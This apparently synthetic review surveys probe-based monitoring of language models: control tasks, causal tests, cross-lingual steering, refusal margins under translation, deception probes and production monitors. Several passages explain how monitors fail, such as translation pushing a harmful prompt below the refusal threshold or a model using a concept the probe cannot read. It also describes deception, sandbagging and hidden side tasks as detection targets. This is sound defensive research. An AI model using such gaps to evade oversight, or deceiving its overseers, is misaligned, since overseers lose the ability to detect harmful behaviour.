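Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how well a probe can do by memorising words. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

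| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could learn random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form, though the linear probe also memorised many of the random labels.

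*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design for being unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises each word's label.

A control should instead preserve any shortcut the probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether activations from a model's reasoning would recover an answer when patched in. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Taboo experiments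 had no such control.

### Testing use by changing activations

A probe that passes a control task may still detect information that the model does not use. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe relies on. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model depends on that property.

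Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. The model judged factual statements while instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features, then ranked those features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change to each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one.

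Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a large change in a probe's score can accompany a small change in behaviour.

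The difference was smaller on held-out data. When the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Some difference is also expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

The same method could show whether a model uses a concept in a form that a probe misses. Suppose a second probe finds the re-encoded concept along a direction *v*, of length 1 and at right angles to *w*. As in the interchange test for metaphors, the researcher takes an activation from an input without the concept and replaces its component along *v* with the component from an input that contains the concept. The original probe's score at that layer does not change, because *v* and *w* are at right angles. If the model's answer changes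 as it would with the concept present, the concept can guide behaviour from a direction that does not affect the probe's score. Applying the same probe method to later layers would then test step 3. If the concept appears there in its usual form, the model has converted it, and the operator may only need to move the probe. If it never appears in that form, the model has another pathway. The test would also need control swaps along random directions, since an unnatural activation could change the answer for unrelated reasons.

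### Grammar in seventeen languages

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, compared reading and steering across 17 languages in the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. The concept was subject-verb agreement ("she runs" rather than "she run"). He trained a linear probe for each language and tested it on the other 16, which gave 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two languages differed more in syntax (the correlation between syntactic distance and accuracy was −0.66).

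The probes were less reliable in the more distant languages, which may explain part of what looks like rotation that grows with distance. The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than chance even on their own languages. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Removing them also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much of the original trend came from poor probes.

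Rahbar then added each language's direction to the activations while the model read another language. He measured the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Adding another language's direction raised this difference by an average of 2.85 more than adding a random direction, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 17. The average effect on other languages was positive for all 17 source languages, including the four whose probes had failed.

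The benefit over random directions declined slightly with distance (correlation −0.22), but the trend was not statistically significant when Rahbar shuffled the languages rather than the pairs (*p* = 0.155). Treating the 272 pairs as independent gives a much lower *p*-value (0.0006), but they are not independent, because each language appears in 32 pairs and one unusual language can affect many results.

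The result shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that later layers cannot use a direction. It also supports part of the argument from downstream use, since later layers responded to directions learned from other languages. But a modest trend could easily go undetected with only 17 languages, so the result does not show that steering works equally well at every distance. Grammatical agreement may also behave differently from deception or harmful intent.

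### Prompts with the same intent

Ahnouch and Elaachak developed a formal account of when a safety score can survive a change of form. People first decide which prompts have the same safety-relevant intent, without consulting the model. A prompt, its translations and its paraphrases form a class called a semantic fiber. The account represents the activation for a prompt *x* as

*h*(*x*) = *Wz*(*x*) + *ε*(*x*)

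Each column of *W* is a direction along which one feature changes the activation, *z*(*x*) lists how active each feature is, and *ε*(*x*) is a small error. A linear reader *u*, such as a probe, gives the prompt a margin:

*M*(*x*) = *u* · *h*(*x*) − *τ*

The system refuses when *M*(*x*) is above zero. Without the error term, two prompts in the same fiber have margins that differ by:

*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′) = (*W*ᵀ*u*) · (*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′))

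The margin is constant on the fiber exactly when *W*ᵀ*u* is orthogonal to every such difference. The activations can still vary in ways that don't affect the margin. A monitor doesn't require a constant margin, because margins of 1 and 3 both lead to refusal.

A small case shows when a better reader can help. It adapts one of their constructions to three dimensions. Harm lies along (1, 0, 0), the reader is also (1, 0, 0), and *τ* is 1. A harmful English prompt has the activation (2, 0, 0) and a margin of 1. Two language features lie along:

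*b*₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *b*₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Translation lowers the first feature by 2, which leaves (0.8, −1.6, 0). The margin is now −0.2, so the system does not refuse. But the reader (1, −0.75, −0.75) does not respond to either language feature and still responds fully to harm, so it gives the translated prompt a margin of 1 again.

If *b*₂ is (0.6, −0.8, 0) instead, the original reader overlaps with the two language features exactly as much as before, so its fault looks the same. But *b*₁ + *b*₂ is now (1.2, 0, 0), which points along the harm direction. A translation that lowers both features by 1 turns (2, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0, 0), the same activation as an English prompt with a harm signal 40% as strong. Any linear reader that is unaffected by both language features is also unaffected by harm.

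In general, no linear reader can respond to harm and ignore every change of language if some combination of the language features equals the harm direction. If the harm direction is at a small angle *θ* to the space those features span, a suitable reader exists, but its length is at least 1/sin *θ*. At 5 degrees, the reader is more than 11 times as long as the harm direction and can amplify small errors accordingly. In one artificial dataset, such a reader had a length of about 92 and was right only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

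The condition rules out a perfectly constant margin but still allows useful detection. In an artificial dataset that met the condition, a reader reached a balanced accuracy of 98.8%.

Later layers also have to read a concept to use it, so the account applies to them as well as to probes. When harm and language overlap completely, a linear component of the model has the same difficulty separating them as a linear probe. In the first version of the small case, however, a later layer could use the better reader while the monitor uses the original one. The model would then act on harm that the monitor missed, without first converting how that harm is encoded.

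All but one of the tests of this account used artificial data. The exception used a multilingual sentence encoder to score 300 professionally translated news sentences for similarity to a harmless query. About 98% of the length of the query direction lay within the space of language differences. The exactly constant reader worked badly on new sentences. A compromise reader reduced variation between translations by 7% in the languages used to build it and by 13% in other languages.

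### What survives translation

Ahnouch and Elaachak motivate their account with a finding from Oppong and colleagues that harmful prompts in low-resource languages keep their meaning but lose most of the English refusal signal. They conclude that the concept is present but does not reach the safety mechanism.

The original study gives better evidence that the signal is lost than that the meaning survives. It reports high similarity between literal and localised prompts in the same language, not between English prompts and their translations, so this similarity cannot show that meaning survived translation. Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and recommend testing it by replacing activations.

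They also estimated how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal. The probability averaged about 1% for both versions of the prompts, and it did not closely follow how much of the English signal a language retained. Hausa retained almost none but had the highest probability, at 3.57% for literal prompts. Swahili retained the most on average and had a probability of 0.22%. The estimates rely on a fixed list of refusal phrases, which would miss a refusal in an unexpected language, so they are a weak test of the link between signal and behaviour.

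Ivanova ran the missing kind of intervention, but in other languages. Adding the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations reduced its compliance with harmful prompts from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Later layers could therefore use this direction to produce refusals in languages where the model seldom refused. The few refusals that occurred without the added direction also depended largely on the English direction, not on the directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts.

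This supports step 2 for refusal, since the model's later layers responded to the usual form and not to the others. It does not show that the model had recognised the harm, because a strong enough push could make it refuse harmless requests too. The model may still have used the concept when it did not refuse, since it has to understand a harmful request to help with it.

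## Monitors that read more than one direction

An operator can make a monitor less dependent on a single encoding of a concept by having it read several directions or layers, or by running a separate probe for each subtype of the concept. Each option has a drawback, most often more false alarms.

### Several directions in one score

A linear probe that is given several directions still reads only one, because it combines them into a single weighted sum. Kumar's probes on 50 components worked this way. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a deception probe that reduces each activation to two numbers, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is negated), and then classifies the pair. If the final classifier is linear, the two numbers only help it find a better single direction.

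To detect any one of several encodings, a monitor has to combine the scores in another way, such as by taking the highest. Suppose a model can encode a concept along any one of ten perpendicular directions, with length 2 and standard deviation 0.5, as in the first section's example. A single probe at an equal angle to all ten has an average score of 2/√10, or 0.63, when the concept is present. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, it catches 23% of cases. Ten separate probes, one for each direction, catch 88% if the operator raises their thresholds to keep the combined false-positive rate the same. Neither monitor detects a concept encoded along an eleventh direction perpendicular to these ten.

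*Caught in the Act* (2025) finds several directions by repeated removal, the same method that yielded a hundred directions for harm in the cipher experiments. In both cases, the directions found are not necessarily alternative encodings.

### Choosing a subspace that transfers

A probe can also improve by reading fewer directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to exclude the directions that held only cues from the training data. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the role-play scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

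1. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply, which gave 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples after they had dropped the ambiguous ones.
2. They found the 100 principal components along which these activations varied most.
3. They selected a small subset of the components.
4. They trained a logistic regression probe on the role-play examples, using only the selected components.
5. They tested the probe on other kinds of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

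They selected components in step 3 in two ways. A greedy search repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind of deception. In the other method, which needed no such examples, a language model read the role-play passages with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

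| Probe | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 components contained enough information to detect both kinds of deception, but the original probe had put its weight on the wrong ones. On a third dataset, where the model had to confirm its earlier denial of insider trading, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, and the choice of components made little difference.

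An operator could use the language model's selection but not the greedy search's, because the greedy search needs labelled examples of the deception to be detected. The language model's ratings were an imperfect guide to which contrasts the search chose. The model gave a high rating to a contrast between denying something and giving details, which the search had chosen for two of the three datasets, but only 3 to a contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of projects, which the search had also chosen for two.

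The greedy search selected no component for all three datasets, and it selected only five for more than one. This could mean that each kind of deception has its own subspace, or that the search selected arbitrarily among components that worked about equally well. The study covers one model and one training dataset, and it reports AUROC but not recall at a fixed threshold.

The selected probe still reads one direction, and nothing outside the chosen subspace affects its output. Selection can correct a probe that relied on a misleading cue, but it does not help detect a concept that has rotated out of the subspace.

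### Matched and universal deception probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They built on the instruction probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, writing new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They also wrote pairs that varied only the general wording. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with each pair, then tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

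| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| One universal probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 matched probes for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using its results on that same dataset, and chance makes the best of 16 look better than it is. One of the datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so an AUROC of 0.7 on it has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 0.13 better than it was. The real inflation is smaller, because the probes' errors are correlated and most of the datasets are larger. An operator also couldn't pick the best probe for each message, because they don't know in advance which kind of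 deception it will contain.

Chance doesn't explain all of the gain. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matched probe beat the original probe on 12 of these sets and was among the best three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. They conclude that an operator who knows the kind of deception in advance can reach the ceiling. But the original probe did at least as well on four of the 16 sets, so these results support the weaker claim that matching often helps.

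Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and measured how much each setting affected AUROC. In Gemma, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of settings tested. The Gemma experiment compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it does not show that the layer is generally unimportant. Kumar's probes improved greatly after a change of layer.

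The researchers infer that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. That would explain why the facts mattered so little. But a new instruction also changes the wording and tone, which a probe can use as cues.

Other evidence suggests that a universal probe can do better with broader training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on just one domain (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

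This is consistent with the small gain from Natarajan and colleagues' universal probe. They chose it from probes that were each trained on one instruction pair, while Ying and colleagues trained theirs on every kind of example they tested it on. A shared direction can exist even if no single kind of training data reveals it. Ying and colleagues still warn that a broadly trained probe could miss a new kind of deception.

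Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained the probes in *Telling FIBS* on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, almost all of them about statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. AUROC reached 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and was still rising with the amount of training data. As with varied writing styles and additional cipher families, broader training data improved detection on inputs outside the training set.

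Their method also reduces the effect of offsets. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The monitor used the difference between the probe's two scores:

contrast = *s*("No") − *s*("Yes")

Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out. But on longer tasks, the general question caused false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator with a universal probe may therefore still need to know what to ask about.

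### The false alarms of ten probes

Running separate probes for separate kinds of deception multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If ten independent probes each have a false-positive rate of 1%, and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

If ten independent probes each flag 1% of harmless messages, together they raise about 956 false alarms per 10,000 harmless messages, compared with 100 for a single probe. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, each probe can flag only about 0.1% of harmless messages. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this means raising each probe's threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. If a concept raises its probe's score by four standard deviations, the probe then catches 82% of cases instead of 95%.

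Real probes are not independent. Natarajan and colleagues found that their 16 deception probes fell into four clusters. In the three clusters with more than one probe, the average correlations between probe scores were 0.85, 0.53 and 0.59. The table gives the combined false-positive rate for ten probes that each have a 1% false-positive rate, assuming that every pair has the same correlation and the scores are jointly normal.

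| Correlation between scores | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.85 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1% |

If probes are correlated, adding more of them causes fewer extra false alarms, but it also catches fewer extra inputs, because probes that usually agree tend to miss the same ones. The number of extra false alarms depends on how correlated the probes are on harmless messages, which may differ from their correlation across a mixed test set.

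Perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent scores. For two linear probes with directions *w*_A and *w*_B, the correlation is

(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

where Σ describes how the activations vary. Suppose that activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. Probes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. Ying and colleagues use this quantity to compare probes, under the name Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It explained 98% of the variation in how well their probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Large angles between probes, such as those measured across languages, can therefore overstate how differently the probes behave.

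The operator can avoid estimating correlations by recalibrating the alarm as a whole. To do this, the operator puts the ten scores on a common scale, takes the highest for each stored harmless message, and sets the threshold so that 1% of these highest scores exceed it. Recalibrating this way also takes less data. If the threshold is set just above the highest harmless score, as in the earlier rule, 299 messages are enough to limit the combined false-alarm rate to 1%, while limiting each probe separately to 0.1% takes 2,995.

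The threshold remains valid only while the scores stay stable, and with ten probes there are more scores that can drift. If the harmless scores of one probe rise by one standard deviation, the combined false-alarm rate in the independent case goes from 9.6% to 17%. Averaging the ten scores would make the alarm less sensitive to drift in any one probe, but it would also weaken a signal that only one probe detects, as the single combined direction did in the example with ten encodings.

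### Reading every layer as the model writes

A monitor that reads several layers is more likely to detect a concept that the model converts to its usual form only late in the network. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a monitor from Anthropic. The monitor looks for exchanges that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it updates its score with each token the model writes.

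The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list. At token *t*, its score is

*z*ₜ = *w*₁ · *h*₁,ₜ + … + *w*_L · *h*_L,ₜ + *b*

where *h*₁,ₜ is the activation at layer 1 and *L* is the number of layers. During training, the researchers averaged this score over the last 16 tokens. One token with a score of 8 after 15 tokens with −2 gives an average of about −1.4, so a single spike does not raise an alarm. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

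Training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore weighted the loss, the error that training minimises, towards the tokens with the highest averaged scores *z̄*ₜ:

loss = Σ *q*ₜ · error(*y*, *z̄*ₜ), with *q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*/*τ*)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the error is the one used in logistic regression, and *τ* was 1. If an exchange had only two averaged scores, −3 and 2, they would get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. So the probe can give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without a penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the error a lot.

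Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of ordinary chats were refused. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded when the probe read all layers, and the success rate was higher when it read fewer layers. The comparison does not separate plain requests from re-encoded ones, so it does not show how much the extra layers help detect re-encoded requests.

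Probing extra layers takes little computation. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In the full system, a language model trained as a classifier also scores any exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). The researchers ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

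The probe's scores correlated less with the language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked well. A second monitor of a different kind can still have its own gaps, as the activation oracles trained on Taboo models did.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose a different design for detecting cyberattack requests. Their probes read one middle layer but several directions. In one version, a small neural network transforms each token's activation into *y*ⱼ, and the score is

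*s* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Each direction *v*ₕ contributes its highest value anywhere in the text, so a short harmful passage counts in full even in a very long input, where averaging over all tokens would dilute it. However, a longer harmless text has more chances to produce a high score, which is also the drawback of running many probes. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set the threshold. Passing the 8% of cases with intermediate scores to a language model lowered the error rate below that of either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

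The benefit of combining layers and tokens in more complex ways seems to depend on the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the average of linear probes at six layers with two designs that combine information across layers and tokens. On the agent tasks with the open model Kimi K3, the linear average had an AUROC of 0.89, and the other two designs had 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs were within 0.05 of one another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more of the hidden side-task steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. But the researchers set the thresholds for that rate using the harmless steps in the test data, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.
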